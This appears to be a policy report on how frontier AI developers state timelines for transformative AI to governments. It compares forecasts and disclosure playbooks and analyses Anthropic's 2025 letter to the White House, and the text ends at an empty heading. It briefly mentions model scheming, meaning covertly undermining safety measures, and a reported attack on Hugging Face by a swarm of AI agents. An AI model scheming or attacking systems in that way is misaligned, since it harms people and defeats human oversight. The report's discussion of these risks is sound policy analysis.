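# How candidly AI developers should brief governments on when transformative AI may arrive

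## What it means to brief a government on AI timelines

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their leaders expect to have systems within a few years that could do most of the work people now do at a computer, including the research that produces new AI systems. Officials want to know when such systems may arrive because agencies hire and legislatures draft laws over periods of years, and a sensible plan for a system due in 2028 would be very different from a plan for one due in 2050. When officials ask, a company must decide how much of its own view to share and how precisely to state it.

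Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, told a Senate subcommittee that conversations inside AI companies and in policy circles differed most on the subject of human-level AI (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024). She said people in policy circles often treated it as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the companies took it as a serious goal. Many of those engineers thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. The gap has since narrowed. Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress by an outside group called the AI Futures Project, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

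### Terms, and four kinds of statement

In this report, transformative AI means AI that can replace people in most work they can do remotely, including AI research. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on their own for hours, days or weeks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly human-level AI across many fields, though almost everyone who uses the term defines its limits differently. AI R&D automation is a narrower term for AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems.

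A timeline is an estimate of when a stated level of capability will arrive, ideally with a probability for each date. A dated forecast is a claim that a described capability will, or could, exist by a named date. A developer is candid if it tells officials what it believes, along with its probabilities, evidence, doubts and interests, so it can fall well short of candour without saying anything false.

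Officials hear several kinds of statement about AI progress, often from one witness in one sitting. Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project. In a five-minute talk to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, made four kinds:

- a forecast: about a 50% chance that the companies automate AI research by the end of 2028;
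- a goal: Anthropic and OpenAI intend to reach superintelligence, AI better than the best humans at everything, by automating their own research;
- a claim about present capability: AI already writes almost all the code at such companies;
- an incident: a swarm of about a thousand AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

An investigator can already check the attack and the claim about code, but nobody can score the forecast before 2029. A goal is the easiest of the four to misread, because a company may set a date it thinks it will probably miss. OpenAI's target of an AI researcher by March 2028 does not by itself show how likely OpenAI thinks it is to meet that date.

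Measurements can also mislead. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in May 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. That result describes one model on one set of software tasks. Getting a date for transformative AI from it requires extrapolating a trend and assuming that the trend leads to transformative AI. The date depends heavily on such assumptions. Working from overlapping evidence in November 2026, the AI Futures Project tried several methods of extrapolation on one milestone, and their central dates ranged from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

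### No agreed date

Outside forecasters disagree by decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2050 if that happens; superforecasters said 2047. Some of the earliest dates are in the AI Futures Project's 10 November revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

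Part of the gap comes from differing definitions and part from timing, since the panel answered half a year before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. But plenty of disagreement remains, and it isn't new. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the same panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

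### Private briefings, public statements and required reports

A developer can answer the official behind closed doors, in public, or in a report that a law obliges it to file.

AI developers routinely talk to governments in private. Semafor reported that in September 2026 frontier labs were giving Senate staff feedback on the text of an AI bill that the public had not seen. A private briefing on timelines can include material that would help a competitor, and the speaker can admit doubts that would look bad in a headline. But outsiders cannot correct the briefing or hold the company to it afterwards, and two offices may hear different accounts.

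Anyone can later quote a company's public statements back to it, whether they come from testimony, published submissions, essays or interviews. These statements also reach rivals, investors and foreign governments, so companies have reason to trim them. With a legally required report, the legislator chooses the question and the deadline and can penalize a false answer, but the report's usefulness depends on how good the question is. In 2024, Toner asked Congress to write the then-new reporting requirements for advanced AI into statute, as part of a set of transparency rules that she thought would significantly shrink the information gap between companies and government.

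A company can give public and private readers quite different impressions of the same finding. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's work, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic publicly described the boost its researchers got from AI as large, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Neither version appears to have been untrue. The private reader here was an evaluator and the subject was present speed, but a developer could just as easily leave the uncertainty out of a public forecast of when transformative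 AI will arrive.

### What a candid answer contains

A company that answers a government's question about AI timelines can be more or less candid about the date it expects, how likely it thinks that date is, what it means by "transformative AI", its evidence, and its own interests.

A forecast date should come with the conditions it assumes. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not been very clear about whether it was forecasting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI progress down. It chose the second, and its forecasts now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. The difference matters to a government because it is one of the few bodies able to slow progress down.

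A forecast can also become outdated within months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) recorded that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The term refers to the point at which a company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A senator who on 30 September wrote down Kokotajlo's estimate of a 50% chance of automated research by the end of 2028 would have had an outdated number by mid-November, when Kokotajlo and his colleagues judged much the same milestone likely in 2027.

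Most of the trouble in communicating probability comes from small words such as "could" and "expect." For example, a speaker can honestly say "Transformative AI could arrive by 2027" whether they put the chance at 5% or 90%. A speaker who says "We expect transformative AI to arrive by 2027" claims that arrival is more likely than not. If 2027 ends with no such system, only the speaker who said "expect" has an error to explain, even though forecasts made at 60% should be wrong four times in ten.

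Even the word "expect" is ambiguous. A company might give 20% to arrival in 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spread the rest over later years or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the cumulative odds don't pass 50% until 2030, so the company could say it expects arrival in either year. Giving the official all four percentages would remove the ambiguity with little extra effort.

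Forecasters also use different definitions of what will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher need only be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system could exist inside one company for some time before anything met the Institute's test. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed checking whether one trained only on knowledge up to 1911 could derive general relativity, as The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now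 Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) described. Toner argued in 2024 that policymakers did not need a perfect definition to act. That seems right for the general measures she proposed, but not once somebody predicts a year.

Evidence is the part of a briefing that officials are least able to assess on their own. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. A Senate office shown the same conclusion on a slide would have had little chance of spotting these problems.

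Kokotajlo disclosed his interests to the senators at the start, telling them that he had worked at OpenAI and had resigned partly because he lost confidence in the company. Hassabis estimated in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, then moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029 in October 2026. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, among others, take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The admission is honest but awkward, because anyone who heard the urgent language now has to guess how much of it reflected his actual estimate.

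### What developers know, and what they stand to gain

Developers work with models that the public has not seen, watch what those models do for their own staff, and know how much computing power they plan to use next year. The closest outside look at this so far is METR's 11-week study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of a general capability index had grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, which is hard to establish from outside the company. The models behind the speed-up were unreleased, and three of them had finished training between July and October 2026.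 In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi noted that one could still argue from public models alone that the pace had not changed apart from a jump at Mythos.

In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that policymakers find it difficult to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most research happens inside the labs. Anthropic nevertheless redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish cited commercial sensitivity and the danger of giving others a roadmap for going faster. The worry about a roadmap seems fair, but the company's commercial interest also favors redaction, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led to it.

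METR's report changed forecasts even in redacted form. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project shifted his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and his group named the report as the biggest single influence on its new forecasts. Mowshowitz found this exasperating, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same about themselves for months. He has a point, but forecasters had some reason to wait for a nonprofit's assessment, because Anthropic was preparing a stock-market debut and stood to gain if people believed its models were improving fast.

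Developers also know more about their current models than about when transformative AI will arrive. Even with inside access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained significantly uncertain about how to put the evidence together. An official should probably give a lot of weight to a developer's account of its current models, if someone independent has checked it, and rather less to its date for transformative AI. Such checks are feasible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

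People often suspect companies of shortening their timelines to raise money, and Toner described enormous pressure to attract investors and scarce talent. A government that believes in a near date may also sign larger contracts. But a near date also invites regulation, so a company that fears new rules has a motive to be vague in front of a legislature. Hassabis, who himself predicts a near date, holds that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Because companies have motives both to shorten their timelines and to be vague about them, an official can't correct for these motives by adding a fixed number of years to a company's estimate.

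### The case for warning, and two objections

The main argument for briefing governments early is that they act slowly, mostly for good reasons. It takes time to protect a model from theft by a foreign state, build a public body that can test models, or prepare labour policy for the loss of office jobs. If a testing programme takes two years to set up and there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, a government that waits for certainty accepts a one-in-five chance of having no programme when it needs one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly concluded in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that some preparation is warranted despite substantial uncertainty about how much automation will speed up progress. It added that a government caught unprepared by disruption may respond to public anger with badly reasoned measures,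 such as broad bans on new data centres.

Critics object that an official who hears that decisive technology is two years away may try to reach it before a rival country does, and so speed up its arrival. They also object that a speaker who gets a date wrong will have less credibility when giving a later, better warning. So far, the companies' predictions have been more accurate than their reputation for hype would suggest. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18.

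## What published playbooks tell developers to say

Since 2023, researchers inside and outside the frontier AI developers have published playbooks for what these companies should do as they approach transformative AI. The playbooks cover measures ranging from protecting models against theft to testing them for dangerous abilities, and most include only a few lines about governments. In those lines, the researchers generally recommend that companies tell officials more about what AI can do and how dangerous it might become, but rarely that they say when transformative AI may arrive.

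The omission goes back to an early survey of expert opinion. In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society about 50 possible practices, and 51 answered. Of those, 86.3% agreed that developers should publish their views about AGI risk, 78.4% that they should register very large training runs with a government in advance, and 72.5% that they should notify governments before deploying powerful models.

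Those figures are weaker endorsements than they seem, because the average practice on the list had 85.2% support and notifying a government was among the five practices with the lowest average scores. Schuett and colleagues also chose whom to invite, so the percentages reflect the views of a selected group of specialists.

None of the 50 practices mentions timelines in its title. Respondents could also suggest their own practices, and some of these were more relevant to timelines. They wanted developers to forecast the technology's risks and benefits systematically, and to report how far their models could automate AI research. They also suggested an annual report comparing the impacts a company had predicted with the actual ones, along with its evidence and assumptions. If companies had started doing this in 2023, officials would now have three years of results to help them judge each company's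 forecasts.

### Capabilities, risks and dates

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers' safety efforts, wrote one of the more direct playbooks, AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do*. He asks companies to inform policymakers about AI capabilities and, once there is better evidence, about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and scheming (a model behaving well while covertly undermining safety measures). He also wants each company to publicly describe the worst outcome it finds plausible and say how likely it thinks such outcomes are.

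Stein-Perlman thought AI that could massively speed up AI research might plausibly appear as early as 2027, and he used that year as a deadline for companies to prepare much stronger security. But he did not ask companies to give officials their own dates for when such AI might arrive.

Similarly, the goals that Sam Bowman set out for Anthropic in September 2024 include no separate item on briefing governments about when transformative AI may arrive. Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at the company, was giving his own opinion of what it would have to achieve, and he expected most colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. One goal was to have well-calibrated forecasts of when dangerous capabilities would emerge and when safeguards against them would be ready. He wanted these mainly for Anthropic's own planning. The company tries to design its tests to trigger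 some margin before a model becomes dangerous, and a good forecast would show how large that margin needs to be. He also wanted clear demonstrations of emerging risks that policymakers could follow.

Bowman did assume that transformative AI, if possible, will probably arrive this decade. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who wrote a long reply, took "probably" to mean more than 50% and put the chance of arrival before 2030 at about 35% himself. But Bowman had introduced all his assumptions as only plausible enough to plan around. Greenblatt found it hard to tell how much confidence the two phrases together conveyed, and an official would have too.

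Joshua Clymer came closest to making a date the central message. His *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) is a plan for an imaginary developer called Magma, whose only aim is to reduce the risk that AI systems, or people using them, will disempower democratic governments. Clymer thought the easiest improvement companies could make was to explain plainly how extreme the risks were, how prepared anyone was, and what had to happen next. He thought the most important fact was that developers would plausibly build wildly superhuman AI within four years, and he complained that no company seemed to be saying so and explaining the implications.

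That complaint is now out of date. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) could cite leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic who estimated that AI research would be fully automated by 2028. Clymer's own wording, "plausibly", doesn't give an official a probability to plan with.

IFP mainly recommends that companies publish evidence that would let outsiders make their own forecasts. It wants them to publish measures of general AI capability, results on the specific tasks that make up AI research, and data on how far they have automated that research. It also wants them to disclose their risk management, incidents, and the documents that set out how their models should behave. In its more detailed requests, IFP asks companies to report how often people still review or correct the AI's work on each type of task, how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people,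 and how far their internal models outperform the ones they sell.

Officials who had everything on IFP's list would know much more than they do today, but they would still lack the company's own forecast. The omission matters because people can draw quite different conclusions from similar evidence. IFP cites a simple model from METR in which AI automates over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while the companies' leaders gave 2028 for full automation. If a company published both its data and its forecast, officials could see which assumptions account for the gap.

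### Before or after the evidence

Clymer wants companies to speak early, and he puts raising awareness at the top of Magma's preparations, to begin before AI makes the company's software research about three times faster. One reason is that security experts told him that defending models against the most capable states requires close work with government agencies, which know how such attacks succeed, and that a company cannot leave this to the last minute. He also suspects that the political will to impose strict security might appear only in the last two years before AI becomes extremely dangerous. If he is right, companies have to start briefing officials before many of them are inclined to act.

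Bowman and Stein-Perlman put more weight on evidence, at least where the danger comes from the AI itself. Bowman noted that much safety work involved speculation, because the systems that would pose the greatest risks did not yet exist. Once a risk started to appear in real models, he thought it was worth considerable extra effort to demonstrate it simply and rigorously. A sceptical official can then watch a model misbehave and doesn't have to trust the company's judgment about the future. But a demonstration is possible only after the risk has begun to emerge, and some measures a government might want to take in response need years.

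*4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (TIME, 2024), by Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, and Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes that developers inform the public when they first observe that a model has reached a major new capability. Each developer's own safety plan would define which capabilities count. The developer would disclose only that the capability exists, not its methods, and the federal AI Safety Institute could pass on the news without naming the company. The article also proposes publishing the goals and principles that companies train models to follow, publishing companies' arguments that their models are safe, and protecting whistleblowers.

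The capability notice requires no forecasting skill and can't turn out to have named the wrong year. But each company would decide for itself what counts as a major capability, and the notice would not come very early. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that a frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. Immediate notice would give officials those months to act, which might be enough time to call in the company and test the model. Setting up a two-year testing programme would require a forecast made well before the capability existed.

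Some of the 2024 proposals have since become law, mostly in other forms. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use internally, and SB-53 protects some whistleblowers. According to IFP, neither requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would go further and require developers to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI development, including in ways that could significantly shorten timelines. This report would be fairly similar to the capability notice, but it would go to the government.

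Ball had joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy by July 2025, when *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) came out. The paper proposed that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

A company can combine both approaches by giving officials a rough forecast now and revising it as its models provide evidence. It would have to accept that some early forecasts will look foolish, a problem it could mostly avoid by following a playbook built around demonstrations.

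### Officials alone, or the public too

Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025) makes the fullest argument against telling only the government. He used AGI to mean a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected that the first company to build one would keep it secret for some months while using it to build even more powerful systems.

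He also expected such a company to tell the White House, mainly to protect itself. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. But if the company had already briefed the president and asked for help keeping the technology away from China, the president would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. A candid, private briefing could therefore protect the company from everyone else's scrutiny.

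Kokotajlo's larger worry was that secrecy would leave too few people to catch mistakes. A few dozen people inside the company would judge whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide how to respond. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts because any of them might leak. He therefore wanted chief executives to promise publicly that they would not train AGI in secret. He also suggested that companies publish their best internal results once their models passed certain benchmark scores, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to their internal models.

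Kokotajlo once thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he believed that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would find out about the milestones whether or not Americans were told. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That case shows that secrecy can keep information from a country's own legislators without keeping it from a rival, but it is weak evidence about how today's rivals would respond to an announcement. Kokotajlo acknowledged that openness would let some bad actors learn things sooner, and he was not confident in his specific recommendations.

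The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a 2026 supplement to the successor of the *AI 2027* scenario, goes much further. It imagines the United States and China agreeing to regulate AI development together, and recommends making almost all AI research public while keeping the models themselves in secure data centres. The main reason is that when only the government receives the latest information, the only technical experts officials can consult about it work for the companies they are trying to regulate. Sharing the information with academics and rival companies would help, and publishing it would let anyone find the errors.

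The plan estimates that under full openness about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects, compared with about 14% if researchers worked in sealed data centres. These are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. They still preferred openness because they feared bad regulation more than secret projects.

The same problem also comes up in more everyday work. *Total research transparency would be nice* is by someone who had just spent months preparing a public account of loss-of-control risk at AI companies, with several organisations involved. The post's complaint is that, under current norms, outside evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to share.

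IFP generally favours public disclosure, but would let companies give some particularly sensitive information to the US government alone. It thinks disclosure would not change the balance between leading American and Chinese companies, because most of them already understand the general technical measures it wants published. It makes an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Noam Kolt and colleagues, also recommends that developers report safety-critical information to industry and civil society, not just to government.

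IFP would not make companies publish their automation data, however. It wants Congress to require disclosure about risk management, incidents and the intended behaviour of models, and it hopes that employees will press their leaders to share the rest. That hope seems optimistic, because Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that companies will be reluctant to release the automation data, which forecasters need most.

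The case for secrecy is weaker for timelines than for algorithms. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a system from a company's list of probabilities by year, though the list may affect the rival's plans or the company's share price. Some of the evidence behind the list may need protection, but the company could publish the list and show that evidence only to officials and an independent evaluator.

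Publication also lets outsiders check whether a company acts as though it believes its own forecast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was predicting AGI by 2026, but in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Stein-Perlman noted that the company had no plan to reach the necessary level of security by then.

### Informing officials or persuading them

For most of the period Stein-Perlman's playbook covers, companies are supposed to inform policymakers and avoid getting in the way of good policy. Near AGI, which he defines as AI that can make top human scientists obsolete, a company should inform the US government and convince it to stop anyone from building far more intelligent systems for a while. This would allow time to build systems trustworthy enough to take over the hardest decisions, which he assumes could take another five to ten years. The company should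 even use its AGI to make the government more willing to make sacrifices for such a policy.

A briefing with that purpose is lobbying, even if its contents are accurate, and officials should know that. AI Lab Watch recommends that companies publish the outline of their plan, except where publishing would be costly or would undermine the plan. This exception is wide enough that a company could use it to withhold its strategy from the public, and perhaps from some of the officials it was trying to convince.

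Bowman, by contrast, listed no tasks for the period after AI becomes broadly superhuman, because he expected governments to be so involved by then that the company would have few major decisions left to make. He hoped that legitimate and wise institutions would make them. Greenblatt objected that this left no clear plan for what should happen next. He wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more between transformative AI and anything wildly superhuman, and worried that a government without a plan would build the stronger systems as fast as it could. He thought US officials looking for help at that point might well adopt the plans that people at the companies were already writing.

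Greenblatt seems right about this. An official who hears that transformative AI may arrive in 2028 will want to know what to do about it. If the company has no answer, the official may have to improvise one, because few people outside the companies will have thought about the question for as long.

Others want to settle the facts first and leave the policy for later. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposes that developers publish their safety frameworks and system cards, which describe a model and the results of its safety tests. This could help policymakers decide whether further regulation is warranted. Ball and Kokotajlo made a similar argument in TIME. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, but they agreed that a public without good information might pass clueless laws or fail to act when it should. People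 who can't agree on a policy can still agree on disclosure, which probably explains why so many proposals start there. This position isn't neutral, however, because waiting for more evidence also benefits companies that would prefer to avoid new rules.

A developer can make its advocacy easier to judge by separating its estimates from its requests. Stein-Perlman suggests that companies might give their odds of an extreme outcome both overall and if the government takes no major action. Suppose a company put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% without government action and 4% with the policy it favours. An official could question each number and would know how much the company expects its policy to achieve. A company could do the same for timelines, giving one set of dates for unrestricted progress and another for progress under the rules it proposes.

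Even then, officials will look at what the company is doing. Clymer worried particularly about a developer that had fallen behind, because officials might see its warnings as an attempt to slow the leader while it caught up. He thought pausing its work could make such a company more credible, because it would be giving up so much. Yet *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* also tells Magma to improve its AI about as fast as it can until AI is speeding up research threefold, and Clymer lists lost credibility among the downsides. Magma would therefore give most of its early warnings while developing AI at that pace.

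## The March 2025 submissions to the White House

On 23 January 2025, President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan, a list of steps the federal government would take to keep the United States ahead in AI. His Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then invited the public to contribute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all replied in the first half of March, but only Anthropic told OSTP when it thought transformative AI might arrive.

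### A request that did not ask for dates

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) gave respondents until 15 March and a maximum of 15 pages. OSTP asked for the highest-priority policy actions and suggested about 20 topics, including chips, energy, education, export controls and risks. It did not ask what respondents expected AI to be able to do, or by when.

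A company with a forecast had to volunteer it, and the setting was awkward. The government might publish whatever it received, so respondents had to leave out confidential business information, which probably included much of a developer's best evidence that transformative AI would arrive soon. Officials had also stated their priorities. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) presented the plan as a way to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI, and the formal request added that unnecessary burdens should not hamper private companies. All three developers used the language of American leadership.

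NITRD, the federal research coordination office that collected the replies, posted 10,068 of them. Just Security listed AI companies, think tanks, a business lobby and a news publishers' group among the respondents. In April, NITRD (2025) announced that officials would also consider the replies when updating a national plan for AI research, which would focus on the federal role over the next three to five years. An estimate of what AI might do by 2027 or 2028 would have been useful for that plan, though nobody had requested one.

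### Anthropic's letter

Anthropic (2025) answered on 6 March with a ten-page letter that defined "powerful AI" by four properties. Such a system would have Nobel-level intellect and would work independently for long periods, asking for clarification when needed, as a very capable employee would. It would also be able to use every interface that a person doing digital work has today, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

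This is a fairly good definition by the standards of the field, because an official can picture the system and see roughly why it would matter. It would be harder to use for judging whether the forecast had come true. The interfaces and connections to equipment are easy enough to check, but no exam measures whether a system is as capable as a Nobel laureate, whose reputation usually rests on discoveries that took years. Anthropic also gave no success rate for the long tasks, and a system that completes a week's work nine times in ten is far more useful than one that completes it one time in ten. It did not mention cost or say how many copies would run at once, though its comparison of powerful AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" implies a great many.

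Anthropic did not always use "powerful AI" as it had defined the term. It wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic, although by its own account none yet existed. It also referred to the "next generations" of powerful models, which implied that a first generation already existed. A hurried reader could have been unsure whether powerful AI was two years away or already available.

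The letter contains two forecasts. On the first page, Anthropic stated without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. After defining the term, it wrote that, based on current research, such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the conclusion, it repeated the first forecast but added "We believe", and a few lines later it asked officials to take seriously the "possibility" of rapid development. It gave no probability for any of these statements and no reason why they might be wrong.

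The two forecasts are also a little odd together. If "will" meant a 95% chance by January 2029 and "could" meant a 30% chance by the end of 2027, Anthropic would have been putting a 65% chance on the period of less than 13 months in between, though it mentioned nothing special about 2028. More likely, either "could" understated how probable Anthropic thought 2027 was, or "will" overstated its confidence about the whole presidential term, but an official reading the letter could not tell which.

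Anthropic also gave thin evidence for the dates, citing current research trajectories and *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei. It was much more specific about present dangers. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become more capable of supporting some aspects of biological weapons development, and said it had validated this finding in voluntary exercises with the American and British government testing institutes. It had also found that R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek distributed freely online, answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the person asking was obviously malicious. These findings are good reasons for a government to test models in 2025, but they provide little evidence about whether a model will rival Nobel laureates in 2027.

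### "Could emerge" and "we expect"

Anthropic gave a different forecast in the website post announcing the letter. It wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this expectation to Amodei's essay. The post repeats the four-part definition word for word, so the two forecasts differ only in the date and the verb.

The change of verb matters more, because the post's "expect" implies that arrival is more likely than not, while the letter's "could" is compatible with almost any probability. The post's date range also ends earlier, in perhaps April 2027 rather than December, which makes its claim even stronger.

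Two hypothetical companies with very different forecasts could both honestly have written the "could emerge" sentence in the letter. The first gives powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving by April 2027, 25% by the end of 2027 and 60% by January 2029. The second gives 55%, 75% and 90% for the same dates. Only the second could honestly have written the post. The first company's forecast would justify some cheap precautions and close monitoring of the evidence, while the second's would justify reorganizing agencies within the year.

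The officials who had asked for advice received a weaker claim than visitors to the website did. Neither text explains the difference. Several people probably worked on each, and careless drafting seems at least as likely as a decision to tell the two audiences different things. Either way, only the claim in the post can turn out to be wrong. A later section examines how it is holding up.

Four short probabilities would have settled the matter, and Anthropic had five unused pages.

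### What the forecast was for

A date is useful in a policy letter if it changes what officials should do, as Anthropic's clearly did for its request for government testing. Anthropic wanted the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, a body in the Commerce Department that had voluntary testing agreements with developers. It also wanted federal agencies to write national security tests, obtain classified computing facilities to run them on, and hire people who understood both security and AI. This work is slow, so a government that expected powerful AI in 2027 would have needed to start almost immediately. Anthropic added that developers, itself included, should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks. That rule would burden Anthropic, though less than a smaller rival with no testing team.

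The request for economic monitoring depends even more on the forecast, and it probably does less for Anthropic's revenue than any of the others. The company suggested that the Census Bureau add questions about AI to its surveys of how people spend their time and how businesses operate. It wanted the White House to track how investment in computing power related to economic performance, and to work with Congress on how AI might change the tax base. These measures are sensible and cheap enough to be worthwhile even if powerful AI arrives ten years later than forecast. But they are strikingly modest for a technology that Anthropic thought would "fundamentally transform our economy". The company told the government to be ready for ambitious policy responses but did not say what those might do for people who lost their jobs.

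Anthropic also requested classified and unclassified channels between AI companies and the intelligence agencies, along with faster security clearances for industry staff. The channels would carry information about hackers and malicious uses of AI, especially by foreign actors, much as existing centres share information about threats within industries such as electricity. They would help protect models from theft, which serves both the national interest and Anthropic's. Anthropic did not propose using the same channels to brief officials on its timelines, although people with clearances could then have seen the confidential evidence that it had to leave out of a public letter. It also urged the administration to encourage AI companies to disclose more about how they develop, test and secure their models, but did not mention disclosing what they expect those models to become.

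Anthropic wanted tighter export controls on chips. The existing rules did not cover the H20, a chip that Nvidia had introduced for sale to China, and Anthropic called this a loophole. It wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. It also wanted to lower the limit on orders that many countries could place without a licence, which was then 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million. The forecast strengthens the case for these controls, because a lead of a year or two would matter more if powerful AI arrived within that time. Nvidia would lose sales under the controls, but Anthropic buys computing power and does not sell chips, so it would lose little, and the controls would hold back its Chinese competitors.

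The power request served Anthropic most directly. Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and it proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by the same year. The forecast supports the request, because training on that scale would be impossible without the electricity. But a company that needs the government to hurry with permits also has a reason to name an early date. Anthropic also wanted agencies to find every task in which federal employees handle text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to it. The letter lists government agencies among the company's customers, so officials could see that Anthropic might win some of the resulting contracts.

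None of this shows that the forecast was insincere. Anthropic would have wanted electricity and federal customers whatever it believed about 2027, so officials have reason to give those two requests less weight as evidence of its beliefs.

### OpenAI's letter and Altman's testimony

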